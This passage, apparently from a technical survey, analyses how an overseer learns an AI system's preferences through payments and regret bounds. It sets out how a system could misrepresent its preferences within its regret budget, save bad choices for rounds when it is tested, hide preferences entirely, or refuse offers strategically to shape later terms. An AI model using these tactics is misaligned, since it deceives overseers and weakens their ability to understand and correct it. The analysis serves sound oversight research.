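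Varying the payments also helps with a system that always picks option 1. Without payments, a system with utilities (1, 0, 0) and one with utilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) can both pick option 1 forever, so their records would be identical. Under the payment algorithm, the average payments approach 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3 for the first system and 1, 1 and 1 for the second. If the second system kept picking option 1 out of habit, the payment on that option would drop to 0 while the others rose to 1.5. Its regret would then grow by 1.5 in every round until it exceeded the regret budget.

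### Why the average payments reveal the gap

The proof treats the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which the system gains its utility plus the payment and the overseer loses the same amount. The overseer doesn't really lose the system's utility, but a rule that reduces payments as if the overseer did is a good way to learn the system's preferences.

Write $\bar u$ for the average of the system's k utilities. The payments that make every option equally attractive are

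$$p^*(a) = 1 + \bar u - u(a).$$

The equalising payments add up to k and make every option worth exactly $1+\bar u$ to the system. Any other payments with the same total would make at least one option worth more, and the system could choose it. The equalising payments are therefore the overseer's only equilibrium strategy. In the example, $\bar u$ is 0.5, so the payments are 0.8 and 1.2, and each queue is worth 1.5.

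The overseer doesn't know $p^*$, but it can learn to pay nearly as little as $p^*$ would have cost. The adjustment in step 3 is a standard no-regret rule called projected gradient descent, which moves the payments in the direction that would have lowered the last bill. It needs to know only which option the system picked. If $p_t$ are the payments in round $t$ and $R_0$ is the limit on the overseer's own regret, then

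$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^*(a_t) + R_0.$$

Adding the system's utility to both sides shows that the system earns at most $(1+\bar u)T + R_0$ in total. If the system's regret budget is $F$, then no single option would have earned it more than $F$ beyond that. For an option $a$ with average payment $\bar p(a)$, this means

$$T\,[u(a) + \bar p(a)] \le (1+\bar u)T + R_0 + F,$$

and rearranging gives

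$$\bar p(a) - p^*(a) \le \frac{R_0+F}{T}.$$

Therefore, no average payment can be much too high, and none can be much too low either, because both sets of payments add up to k and a shortfall on one option means an excess on the others. With two options, each average payment is off by at most $(R_0+F)/T$.

For two options, $R_0$ is at most about $0.53\sqrt{T}$, or 53 over 10,000 rounds. Suppose the operator assumes a budget of 500, roughly the standard guarantee for exponential weights when payoffs can reach 3. Each average payment is then within 0.055 of the equalising payment, and the estimated gap is within 0.11 of the true gap of 0.4. After a million rounds, the same guarantee limits the error in the gap to 0.011. At one choice an hour, though, 10,000 rounds take nearly 14 months.

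The proof also shows why negative regret doesn't cause trouble here. Because the payments always have the same total, the best single option earns at least $(1+\bar u)T$ whatever the overseer does, and the system earns at most $R_0$ more than that. Its regret therefore never falls below $-R_0$, so it can't build up a large surplus and use it to make misleading choices. The overseer would still have to add any surplus from before the first round to the budget.

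With more options the guarantee weakens, because small excesses on many options can add up to a large shortfall on one. The error is then at most $(k-1)(R_0+F)/T$, and $R_0$ is of order $\sqrt{kT}$. If the system's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, solving for T gives the theorem of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, that the overseer learns every utility to within $\varepsilon$, up to a shared constant, in a number of rounds of order

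$$\frac{k^3 + C^2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and the next section shows that no method can avoid this. With ten options, $C = 5$ and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 350,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Despite these numbers, the result is strong because it applies to every no-regret learning rule, so the overseer needn't know which one the system uses. This is possible because the overseer can pay the system. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar study an optimizer that can influence a learner only through its own moves in a game, and they prove that knowing only that the learner is no-regret isn't enough to steer it successfully. They had to assume a narrower class of learning rules to recover the learner's payoffs.

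### Only differences are learnable

Because regret depends only on the differences between utilities, the operator can learn the agent's preferences only relative to the options it offers. An agent that hated both queues, with utilities of −10 and −10.4, would have the same equalising payments as one with utilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The operator can therefore learn from the payments how much the agent prefers A to B, but not whether it would rather do neither. To find that out, the operator can let the agent stay idle as a third option. If the payments then show that idling is worth 0.2 more to the agent than queue B, the operator learns that the agent works in B only because it is paid to or has no third choice.

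The limitation goes further with several agents, because one agent's utility may depend on which queue a second agent picks. Adding the same amount to all of the first agent's utilities for a given choice by the second doesn't change how the first behaves. The overseer can learn which queue the first agent prefers when the second is in A, and which it prefers when the second is in B. But the overseer can't learn from these choices whether the first agent is better off with the second in A or in B, because the first agent doesn't control where the second goes. To learn which agents benefit from each other's presence, the overseer would need other evidence.

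### What the method costs

In the two-queue example, the agent ends up picking each queue about half the time, so it collects an average of about 1 unit per round, or about 10,000 units over 10,000 rounds. A single unit is enough to outweigh the largest possible difference between two utilities. The incremental method for an agent that responds at once required payments of only 0.4 units.

Part of this cost comes from requiring payments to be nonnegative. Only the differences between payments affect the choices. With two options, a total of 1 would work as well as a total of 2 and halve the bill, since payments of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B also cancel the gap. If the overseer could charge as well as pay, it could charge 0.2 for A and pay 0.2 for B, and the charges and payments would nearly cancel out over the run.

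With several agents, the overseer cannot always avoid a large total payment, even if every agent responds at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a case where one agent's default action leaves the other agents with nothing to gain from any choice. The others' choices reveal nothing about their preferences unless the overseer pays that agent to do something else. The overseer must pay in every round it spends studying the others, so the total grows with the number of rounds needed to learn about them.

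### Signals for several agents

To learn the preferences of several interacting agents, the overseer studies them one at a time. It runs the payment algorithm on one agent and pays each of the others 2 per round to keep to an assigned option. Utilities differ by at most 1, so with the payment the assigned option is better than any other by at least 1. Each departure from it adds at least 1 to an agent's regret, so an agent with a regret budget of $C\sqrt{T}$ can depart at most $C\sqrt{T}$ times.

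But an agent that has complied for a long time may be useless for studying preferences afterwards. Suppose the operator pays our agent 2 to pick A for 1,000 rounds and then 2 to pick B for another 1,000. The agent earns 2,700 in the first half and 2,300 in the second, or 5,000 in total. Always picking A would have earned it 3,400 and always picking B 2,600, so its regret is −1,600. If the operator then starts to study the agent's own preferences, the agent could choose badly for thousands of rounds and still stay within its regret budget.

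The overseer solves this problem by sending every agent a private signal before each round, either naming the option the agent should pick or telling it that its own preferences are being studied. The regret budget applies to each signal separately, so any surplus the agent earned under "pick A" or "pick B" doesn't carry over to the rounds that study its preferences. A single agent studied from the start needs no signals, because the payment algorithm itself prevents a surplus from building up.

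The budget also has to hold at every round, since the overseer uses the results of one study before the next begins. This adds little to the assumption, because a rule that guarantees low regret at round T against every possible sequence of payoffs must also have low regret at every earlier round. Otherwise an opponent could wait until regret was high and then give all the options equal payoffs, so that regret would stay at that level through round T.

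The number of rounds needed grows with the number of combinations of choices, because an agent may have a different preference for each combination of the others' choices. Two agents with two queues each have four combinations, but 20 agents have more than a million. The guaranteed bound on the number of rounds is a polynomial in the number of combinations, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, so it is practical only for small groups or for agents whose preferences don't depend on the others' choices.

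Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed the method mainly to steer agents towards outcomes that the principal prefers. Once the principal knows the utilities, it computes the best outcome it can sustain with recommendations and payments, and offers each agent slightly more than the agent needs to comply. In the long run, a principal that starts out knowing nothing does as well per round as the best guarantee for one that knew all the utilities from the start. The initial study of the agents slows convergence to that guarantee, and the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$.

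### What the overseer has to assume

The theorem makes very weak assumptions about how the system learns, but it relies on several others:

- Payments have a known worth to the system and add to its utility. If the agent values each unit at only half its face amount, the payments settle around 0.6 and 1.4, and the operator reads the gap as 0.8 instead of 0.4. An error of this kind stretches every gap by the same factor and leaves the ranking intact, as a wrong $\beta$ does in the Boltzmann model. A system that cares less about each further unit is harder to handle, because the error then changes with the size of the payment. Scheid and colleagues rule this out explicitly by assuming that players are risk-neutral. What could count as a payment to an AI model at all is a question for a later section.
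- The payments are large enough to offset any gap. If the agent's preference for A were worth 3 units, it would keep picking A with payments of 0 on A and 2 on B. The estimate would approach 2, and the operator should treat it as a lower limit. Payments that stay at the edge of their range are a useful warning that this assumption or the previous one is wrong.
- The system's utility doesn't change during the run. The algorithm averages over all rounds, so it has no way to represent a preference that drifts.
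- The regret budget holds. With several agents, it has to hold for each signal separately. It doesn't matter whether a system sees what every option would have paid or only the payoff of its own pick, as long as it explores enough to notice when the payment on a neglected option has risen.
- The overseer knows the list of options and observes every choice. It doesn't need to know the probabilities behind the choices or what the system earned.

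The first assumption is the most demanding for an overseer of AI systems, because the method measures everything else in units of payment. An overseer can at least see some violations of the regret budget, though the budget may seem harder to justify. In the two-queue example, an agent that picked A in every round would eventually forgo 1.6 units per round. The overseer would then know that the agent either had a very strong preference, didn't care about the payments or wasn't learning, but couldn't tell which from the record.

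### Longer tests in fresh contexts

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, also look for the payment at which the system switches. To make this work for learners, they hold each payment fixed for a long test and run every test in a new context, their term for a signal that the system treats as a separate learning problem. The system has no history in that context, so it has no old totals to overcome and no surplus to use up.

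Suppose the operator wants to find how much better A is than B and knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1. It tests a bonus of 0.25 on B in one context and a bonus of 0.75 in another. If the agent's regret in a context of N rounds is at most $\sqrt{N}$, so that $C = 1$, each test lasts 256 rounds and the agent's regret in each is at most 16. If the agent picks B in at least three quarters of a test's rounds, the bonus was roughly sufficient, and if it picks B in at most one quarter, the bonus was roughly insufficient. Any share in between is inconclusive.

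If the true gap is 0.4, a bonus of 0.75 makes B better by 0.35. The regret budget allows at most 45 picks of A, so the agent picks B at least 211 times, which gives a clear answer. A bonus of 0.25 leaves B worse by 0.15. The budget then allows up to 106 picks of B, so this test may be inconclusive. The two bonuses are far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear answer.

The clear answer lets the operator conclude only that the gap is at most 0.833, not 0.75. An agent could have picked B 192 times, or in three quarters of the rounds, even if B had been worse by up to 16/192, or about 0.083. The operator then repeats the procedure on the smaller range with longer tests. Each pair of tests removes at least a sixth of the remaining range.

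For a single system, Yorulmaz and Başar's method needs on the order of $kC^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which grows only in proportion to the number of options. This is a large improvement on the payment algorithm when there are many options, but the constants matter more when there are few. For two options, $C = 1$ and an error of 0.1, the calculation in the previous proof guarantees success within about 240 rounds, while the bound in the new proof is about 335,000. Under these worst-case guarantees, the new method needs fewer rounds only when there are dozens of options.

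The improvement over the earlier result is larger when there are several agents. For $n$ agents and $M$ combinations of choices, the new bound is of order $Mn^3C^2/\varepsilon^2$, whereas the earlier proof involves $M^5$. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the method remains impractical for large groups.

The main extension is to systems that act in several stages. An agent might first pick a queue and then, if it runs into a problem, decide whether to ask a person for help. The overseer sees only the path the agent took, not what it would have done in the other queue or whether it would have asked for help if a problem had come up. Zhang, Chen and colleagues left this case open because their method requires the overseer to observe each system's complete choice in every round. Yorulmaz and Başar show that a record of the paths taken is enough.

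In this setting, the overseer learns how much better one action is than another at a given decision point, assuming everyone follows a specified plan everywhere else. It pays the agents for following the plan along the path it observes and adds a bonus for the action it is testing. If another agent departs from the plan, the agent under study receives the largest payment, provided it has followed its own part. This payment prevents the others' behaviour on unseen paths from making an alternative look worse to the agent than it would be under the plan.

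These results require many rounds for rare situations. The number of rounds grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is a lower limit on the chance of reaching the decision point when everyone follows the plan. If problems occur in one round out of 20, the bound is 400 times as large as if they occurred in every round. An overseer often cares most about what an agent does in rare situations, such as whether it asks for help when something unusual goes wrong. The number of plans is another obstacle, since ten yes-or-no decision points give a single agent 1,024 plans.

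Yorulmaz and Başar combine this procedure with steering, so the overseer can begin to guide the systems before it has finished learning their preferences. They simulated the combined method in the stag hunt, a simple game of cooperation, and in a small version of poker. In the stag hunt, the simulated players began to follow the recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took longer to improve. These players ran a standard no-regret algorithm, so the simulations show that the procedure can work when its assumptions hold but don't test those assumptions. The guarantee on payments also takes effect slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average payment per round falls in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

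The extension requires the overseer to observe less, but it still assumes a constant utility and payments of known worth. It also relies more on resets: the original algorithm needs no signals for a single system, while the new one may use 26 contexts per option to reach an error of 0.1. With the extension, the overseer also has to know $C$ in advance to decide how long to run each test, and if it guesses too low, a test can give a clear but wrong answer. The original algorithm runs without $C$, which the overseer needs only to judge how accurate the result is.

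The separation between contexts would be easy to guarantee in a program that keeps a separate table of weights for each label. A system that carries lessons from one context into the next may treat a new label as a continuation of the old context, which would bring back the old totals and surpluses. Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing this assumption of separation an important open problem.

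## How much misrepresentation a regret budget permits

Even if contexts are fully separate and every payment has its assumed value, an overseer can't learn a system's preferences exactly in a limited number of rounds. The system can use part of its regret budget to act as if its preferences were slightly different, and its choices won't reveal the difference. The budget and the number of rounds set a minimum for this error, whatever method the overseer uses.

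### A shift that the budget can cover

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Suppose a system's utilities are $u(a)$, but it chooses as if they were $u(a)+z(a)$, where every $z(a)$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The system has a regret budget of $C\sqrt{T}$, and its learning rule keeps its regret within half of that when we measure regret by the shifted utilities. Write $\tilde u_t$ for the shifted payoffs in round $t$. Measured by the system's real utilities, its regret towards any fixed option $a$ is

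$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\tilde u_t(a)-\tilde u_t(a_t)\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z(a_t)-z(a)\big] \;\le\; \frac{C}{2}\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon T.$$

The shift adds at most $\varepsilon$ per round, because no two values of $z$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon \le C/(2\sqrt{T})$, the shift uses at most the other half of the budget, so the system stays within its limit.

Now consider a second system whose utilities really are $u(a)+z(a)$ and which runs the same learning rule. It responds to every payment and signal exactly as the first system does, and it also stays within the budget. The overseer has to give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Rearranging the condition on $\varepsilon$ gives the minimum number of rounds for learning the utilities to within $\varepsilon$:

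$$T \ge \frac{C^2}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 2$ and 10,000 rounds, the budget is 200 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Suppose an agent chooses as if queue A were worth 0.40 more to it than queue B, and its regret is at most 100 if that gap is correct. If the real gap were 0.39 or 0.41, its regret would be at most 100 higher, so still within the budget. Agents with any of these three gaps could produce the same record, so any estimate of the gap is off by at least 0.01 for one of them. To halve this minimum error, the overseer needs 40,000 rounds.

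The argument still holds if the overseer sees the exact probabilities behind each pick. The reason for the shift doesn't matter either, because an agent that has honestly misjudged the gap by 0.01 leaves the same record as one that deliberately misrepresents it by the same amount.

An agent that sees the payments and responds at once can hide more than this. It needs none of its budget for learning, so it could use all 200 on the pretence and shift the apparent gap by 0.02. It could mislead the payment algorithm of the previous section by even more. Suppose its real gap is 0.40 and it answers as if the gap were 0.44. It picks A for 32 rounds and then alternates between the queues, and the overseer estimates the gap at about 0.445, an error of about 0.045. The agent's regret is only about 186, because it incurs none in the rounds when it picks B, the better deal at those payments. The algorithm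 guarantees an error of at most 0.051 for this budget, so the guarantee is close to the best this algorithm can offer.

The method of Yorulmaz and Başar matches the lower bound's dependence on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. A better method could reduce the constants or the dependence on the number of options, but it would still need four times as many rounds to halve the error.

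### How the limit changes with more rounds

For a general budget $F$, the same argument gives a minimum error of $F/(2T)$. This minimum shrinks over time only if the budget grows more slowly than $T$. The three budgets below all allow a regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds.

| Regret budget | Minimum error, 10,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in total | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
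| $2\sqrt{T}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 per round | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A fixed total is unrealistic for a system that has to keep learning about new terms, since the best general guarantees grow like $\sqrt{T}$. A budget proportional to $T$ is easier to find in practice. For example, an agent that keeps picking between two queues at random in 4% of rounds loses 0.02 per round on average if the queues differ by 1. An overseer who knows only that the loss is at most 0.02 per round can never guarantee an error below 0.01. The overseer could learn more if it knew the losses came from random picks, but then it would be relying on a model of the system's mistakes as well as a budget.

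The same arithmetic limits algorithms that learn from human feedback. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies an algorithm that picks options and learns from imperfect sources that compare them. Each source's answers may differ from the ideal by at most $\omega$ in total. Suppose $\omega$ is 200 over 10,000 episodes, and the better of two options should win 52% of its comparisons with a fixed reference, while the other should win 50%. If the sources always answer at random, they are off by 0.02 each time the algorithm picks the better option, so their total error is at most 200. The algorithm receives the same coin flips whichever option is better, so in at least one of the two cases it picks the worse option at least half the time on average and loses about 100 in total.

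For a single system, the limited information in each choice is a minor obstacle compared with the regret budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also derive a lower bound by counting how many sets of utilities the overseer has to tell apart. The overseer has to distinguish 51 values to place one gap on a scale with steps of 0.02. Each choice between two queues conveys at most one bit, so six choices could be enough if the system never made a mistake. The budget raises the requirement to 10,000 rounds. Information matters more for 20 agents with two queues each. The overseer has to learn about 10 million gaps and receives at most 20 bits per round, which takes about 3 million rounds.

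### Two games that look the same

More rounds always help in these examples if the budget grows more slowly than $T$. But an overseer may also have other work to do while it learns, and testing the system may interfere with that work. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that an overseer that wants to avoid large losses in this situation may never learn which set of preferences a system has, even if there are only two possibilities.

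In their example, the overseer picks a row and the system picks a column at the same time. The overseer knows its own payoffs $A$, and it knows that the system's payoffs are either $B_1$ or $B_2$:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&e\end{bmatrix},\qquad B_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&e\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $e$ is a small positive number below 1/2. The table uses $e = 0.1$.

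| Overseer's row | System's column | Overseer's payoff | System's payoff in the first game | System's payoff in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, column 2 is better for the system whatever the overseer does. The overseer should therefore always play row 2, which earns it 0.1 per round. In the second game, the system wants its column to match the overseer's row. The overseer should play row 1 slightly more than half the time, which makes column 1 the system's better choice. The overseer then earns 1 in each round it plays row 2, or almost 0.5 per round on average.

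The system's payoffs in row 2 are the same in both games, so the overseer has to play row 1 to tell the games apart. Playing row 1 earns the overseer nothing, while row 2 would have earned it at least 0.1. An overseer whose average loss in the first game goes to zero must therefore play row 1 in a shrinking share of rounds.

Now suppose that the second game is the real one and the system always picks column 2. The overseer sees exactly what it would have seen in the first game, so it keeps playing row 2 almost all the time. The system loses 1 each time the overseer tests row 1, but gains 1 each time the overseer plays row 2. If the overseer has played the rows $N_1$ and $N_2$ times, the system's regret is

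$$\max(N_1-N_2,\,0).$$

This is zero unless the overseer plays row 1 in more than half the rounds. The system can therefore hide its preferences without adding to its regret. Over a million rounds, the overseer earns about 100,000 when it could have earned almost 500,000.

However, always picking column 2 isn't a no-regret rule, because the system would lose 1 in every round against an overseer who always played row 1. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar solve this by having the system switch to a standard no-regret rule if the overseer tests too much. The threshold depends on the overseer's plan. If the overseer's expected loss under that plan is $g(T)$ in the first game, the system switches only once the loss from testing reaches $\sqrt{T\,g(T)}$.

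For example, suppose an overseer plans 1,000 tests in a million rounds and expects them to produce a total loss of 100 in the first game. The threshold is then 10,000, which would take 100,000 tests to reach. Planning 10,000 tests instead would raise the threshold to about 31,600, which would take about 316,000 tests to reach. The threshold grows more slowly than $T$, so the system is no-regret, but it grows faster than the loss from the planned tests. So for any plan that does well in the first game, some no-regret system defeats it in the second.

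Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar point out that the overseer could steer the system if it knew which game it was playing, so the difficulty lies in learning the system's payoffs. A related problem can arise even when the system always makes the best response. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study such a follower, whose payoffs change at random from round to round. They prove that a leader who knows nothing about the possible payoffs and sees only the follower's actions can't reduce its average loss to zero. If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, its total loss can be as low as order $\sqrt{T}$.

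### Why the payment result still holds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues contrast their positive result with this impossibility and attribute the difference to payments. Payments matter because they let an overseer change a system's incentives directly, but they wouldn't be enough to separate these two games. If the overseer only ever played row 2, the system's total payoffs would be the same in both games, whatever payments the overseer attached to either column. To tell the games apart, the overseer would have to play row 1 at least some of the time.

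The overseer's task also differs between the two results. In the payment model, the overseer makes no move in the game and has no payoff at stake while it studies the system. It can use every round for testing, and the theorem concerns only the number of rounds it needs. In the two games, the overseer has to keep its total loss small while it learns, and each test adds to that loss.

The results also differ in whether the overseer's plan or the system's budget is set first. In the payment result, $C$ is set first and determines how many rounds are enough. In the two games, the overseer commits to a plan first, and a system is then chosen whose budget is large enough to defeat that plan. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar require only that regret stay below some unspecified constant times $f(T)$, so an overseer with such an assumption has no number to compare a finite record with.

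An overseer who uses the payment algorithm throughout can cope with an unknown regret budget, but one who wants to stop testing and act on the result needs to know when it has tested enough.

### A test for a known budget

If the overseer knows the budget in advance, it can tell the two games apart without any payments. The test below is a new derivation and doesn't come from either paper.

Let the system's regret be at most $F$ after every round. The overseer starts by playing row 1 for $N$ rounds. In the second game, each pick of column 2 costs the system 1 during the test, so it can pick column 2 at most $F$ times. In the first game, each pick of column 1 costs it $e$, so it can pick column 1 at most $F/e$ times. A record can fit both games only if it has no more than $F$ picks of column 2 and no more than $F/e$ picks of column 1. The overseer can therefore rule out at least one game if

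$$N > F\left(1+\frac{1}{e}\right).$$

With $F = 1{,}000$ and $e = 0.1$, just over 11,000 tests are enough. If the system picks column 2 more than 1,000 times, the overseer can rule out the second game. Otherwise, the system has picked column 1 more than 10,000 times, and the overseer can rule out the first game.

This test takes up 1.1% of a million rounds. The overseer loses about 1,100 by running it in the first game and about 5,500 in the second, compared with the 400,000 it could lose by never finding out. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the system in that proof could have a larger budget than 1,000. Against the plan with 1,000 tests, it might allow itself a regret of 100,000 before switching. If $F$ were 100,000, the test would need 1.1 million rounds, more than the whole run.

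The test also depends on the smallest difference the overseer has to detect. If $e$ were 0.01, choosing column 1 in the first game would lose the system much less payoff, and the test would need 101,000 rounds. Like any regret budget, $F$ has to be on the same scale as the system's payoffs.

Even after the overseer has identified the second game, the system's regret budget still reduces what the overseer can earn. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that some systems with a budget of $f(T)$ can make any fixed plan lose an amount of order $\sqrt{T\,f(T)}$, even if the overseer knows the system's payoffs. The overseer would like to play row 1 only slightly more than half the time, but this makes column 1 only slightly better for the system, so the system can pick column 2 for many rounds without exceeding its budget. In this example, the overseer does best to play row 1 about 51.5% of the time after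 the test. It can then expect to earn about 465,000 in the whole run, instead of almost 500,000.

### Why the budget has to hold at every round

The test fails if the system only has to meet its budget at the end. In the second game, the system could pick column 2 throughout the test and build up a regret of 11,000. The overseer would conclude that it was in the first game and play row 2 from then on. Column 2 is the system's better choice against row 2, so each further round would reduce its regret by 1. After about 22,000 rounds, its regret would be back to zero and would stay there for the rest of the million rounds. An auditor who calculated regret only at the end would find none, even though the system had misled the overseer from the start.

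As the previous section explained, a rule that guarantees low final regret against every sequence of payoffs must also have low regret at every earlier round. An overseer who has such a guarantee can therefore rely on the test. Merely expecting the system's final regret to be low on this run isn't enough, because the deception may have produced the low total.

The order of play also affects how long the test takes. Suppose the overseer plays row 2 for 100,000 rounds before it begins the test. By then, the system in the second game has earned 100,000 more from column 2 than it would have from column 1. It can pick column 2 for another 100,000 rounds of row 1 before it has any regret, so the test needs about 111,000 rounds instead of 11,000.

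This becomes a serious problem when the overseer has many things to test. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, study an overseer who knows only its own payoffs and wants to find its best fixed plan. It holds each trial plan constant until the system responds as well as it can. They compare two kinds of limit on the system's regret:

- An *anytime* limit applies to the total since the first round and grows with the number of rounds so far. A new trial may then have to outweigh the whole history before the system responds. If each trial has to last as long as everything before it, 20 trials take about half a million times as long as the first.
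- An *adaptive* limit applies to every stretch of rounds, wherever it begins. The system can't use an old surplus to excuse new mistakes, so each trial can be short.

Brown and his coauthors prove that, under mild conditions on the game, an overseer can find a nearly optimal plan in both cases. Their bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of trials under an anytime limit, but polynomially under an adaptive one. In the two games above, an adaptive limit of 1,000 would let the overseer run the 11,000-round test at any time, even after a long stretch of row 2.

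For some games, the exponential growth is unavoidable. Brown and his coauthors construct games in which the system has "safety" options that are fairly good against several of the overseer's moves. A mean-based system leaves these options only when a single move dominates its whole history, so each new observation requires the history to grow by a constant factor. If the system has low swap regret, the overseer can learn its own best plan in these games in a polynomial number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention a similar result from the same work for fictitious play, in which the system always picks the best response to the overseer's average past behaviour. The number of rounds the overseer needs against such a system grows exponentially as it demands more accuracy.

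### What a budget leaves open

A budget limits the total cost of a system's mistakes to itself, so a system can make a few large mistakes or many small ones. With a budget of 200 and no stored surplus, it could depart from its best fixed option this often over 10,000 rounds:

| Cost to the system each time | Number of departures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 (every round) |

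Any single choice is compatible with any preference if the regret budget is at least the largest possible loss in one round. An agent might hide an error even though it strongly prefers to report its errors, or report several hundred even though it strongly prefers to hide them.

A total budget also doesn't restrict when the system makes its mistakes. An agent could behave perfectly for 9,800 rounds and then make the worst possible choice 200 times in a row, or it could save its mistakes for the rounds in which the overseer is testing it. An adaptive limit, which applies to every stretch of rounds, helps only if it is much smaller than the number of rounds in the period that matters. A limit of 200, for example, still allows 200 bad choices in a row.

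Rare situations are especially hard to cover. Suppose a situation arises once in 1,000 rounds, and an agent has a budget of 1,000 over a million rounds, which allows an average loss of only 0.001 per round. The situation arises only about 1,000 times, so the agent could choose the worst option every time and still stay within the budget. To prevent this, the overseer would need a separate budget for that situation, as in the signal and context methods of the previous section.

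Even a system that makes no mistakes in a rare situation reveals nothing about it until the situation arises. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that if a decision point comes up with probability $\rho$ per round, an overseer who accepts a failure probability of $\delta$ needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/(2\delta))}{\rho}.$$

Two systems that differ only at that decision point produce the same record until they reach it. With $\rho = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it takes about 2,300 rounds just to have a 90% chance of reaching it once. The paper's own method is guaranteed to work only after a number of rounds that grows with $1/\rho^2$ instead of $1/\rho$, so it isn't known how many rounds are necessary when a decision point is rare.

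No number of rounds can reveal the system's utility for an option the overseer never offers, because regret compares the system's earnings only with those of the options on the list. If an operator offers queues A and B for 10,000 rounds, the system's utility for queue C doesn't appear in any of the inequalities, so every value of it fits the record. Adding C to the list would solve this for a job queue, but it is less attractive when C is something like switching off the monitoring, because the overseer would have to let the system choose it.

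## Systems that anticipate how their answers will be used

An overseer can misread a system that is still learning, or one that uses part of its regret budget to fake its preferences, but neither case explains why a system would mislead the overseer. A system that looks ahead has a reason to do so, because the overseer uses its answers to set later terms. Economists and computer scientists study this motive in a buyer who values an item at a fixed amount and refuses good offers now to get lower prices later.

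### Learning from a short-sighted buyer

A short-sighted buyer accepts any price up to the value it places on the item and refuses anything higher, regardless of how this affects later prices. In 2003, Kleinberg and Leighton worked out how little revenue a seller can lose while learning from such answers. The IEEE Computer Society, in its *Test of Time 2003 Award*, credited their paper with starting research on how sellers learn from experience with posted prices.

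A price slightly below the buyer's value loses the seller only the difference, but a price slightly above it loses the whole sale. The seller therefore raises the price in steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and raises it again in much smaller steps. The table shows this for a buyer whose value is 0.8, using step sizes from Drutsa's *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017).

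| Step size | Prices the buyer accepts | Price it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 (already refused) |
| 1/16 | None | 0.8125 |
| 1/256 | 12 prices up to 0.797 | 0.801 |
| 1/65,536 | 204 prices up to 0.79999 | 0.800003 |

This takes 222 rounds. If the seller then charges 0.79999 for the rest of 10,000 rounds, it earns about 4.3 less than the 8,000 it could have earned by charging 0.8 every time. The seller loses at most about 2 in each stage, half from the refusal and half from all the accepted prices together. The step size is squared at every stage, so the number of stages and the seller's total loss grow only like $\log\log T$. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

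### What the buyer gains by refusing

If the buyer knows the seller's method, it can behave as if the item were worth only 0.1 to it. It refuses 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and two prices just above 0.1, then pays about 0.1 in every later round. It gives up about 2.9 in total by refusing those five offers, but its payoff over 10,000 rounds is about 7,000, compared with 1.1 if it had answered honestly.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that running a no-regret algorithm does not protect a seller. Against this buyer, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.1, and the seller finds it. They therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. By that measure, the seller loses about 7,000 of 8,000.

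Foresight can also lead a buyer to pay more for an item than it is worth to them in that round. Suppose a seller charges 1 in the first round and then gives the item away in every later round, but only to a buyer who paid. A buyer who values the item at 0.1 loses 0.9 in the first round and gains almost 1,000 afterwards. A forward-looking buyer's purchase therefore doesn't show that they value the item at its price or more.

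### How patience changes the price

Amin and colleagues had online advertising in mind, where many auctions have only one bidder and an advertiser would rather reach a customer today than next month. They model this impatience by multiplying the buyer's payoff in round $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1, but they don't discount the seller's payoff. The sum of the buyer's weights is its horizon, $T_\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the horizon is at most 20 rounds, however long the sales continue.

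The seller's algorithm for a fixed value is very simple. It starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by some $\beta$ just below 1 after each refusal, and leaves it alone after each purchase. Once the buyer starts to buy, it keeps buying, so its only decision is when to start. One more refusal at price $p$ costs it $v-p$ now and saves it $(1-\beta)p$ in every later round, which is worth about $(1-\beta)p\,T_\gamma$ to it in total. It starts buying when the two are equal, at a price of about

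$$p = \frac{v}{1+(1-\beta)T_\gamma}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, Amin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100/101, so each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. A buyer with value 0.8 then does best as follows:

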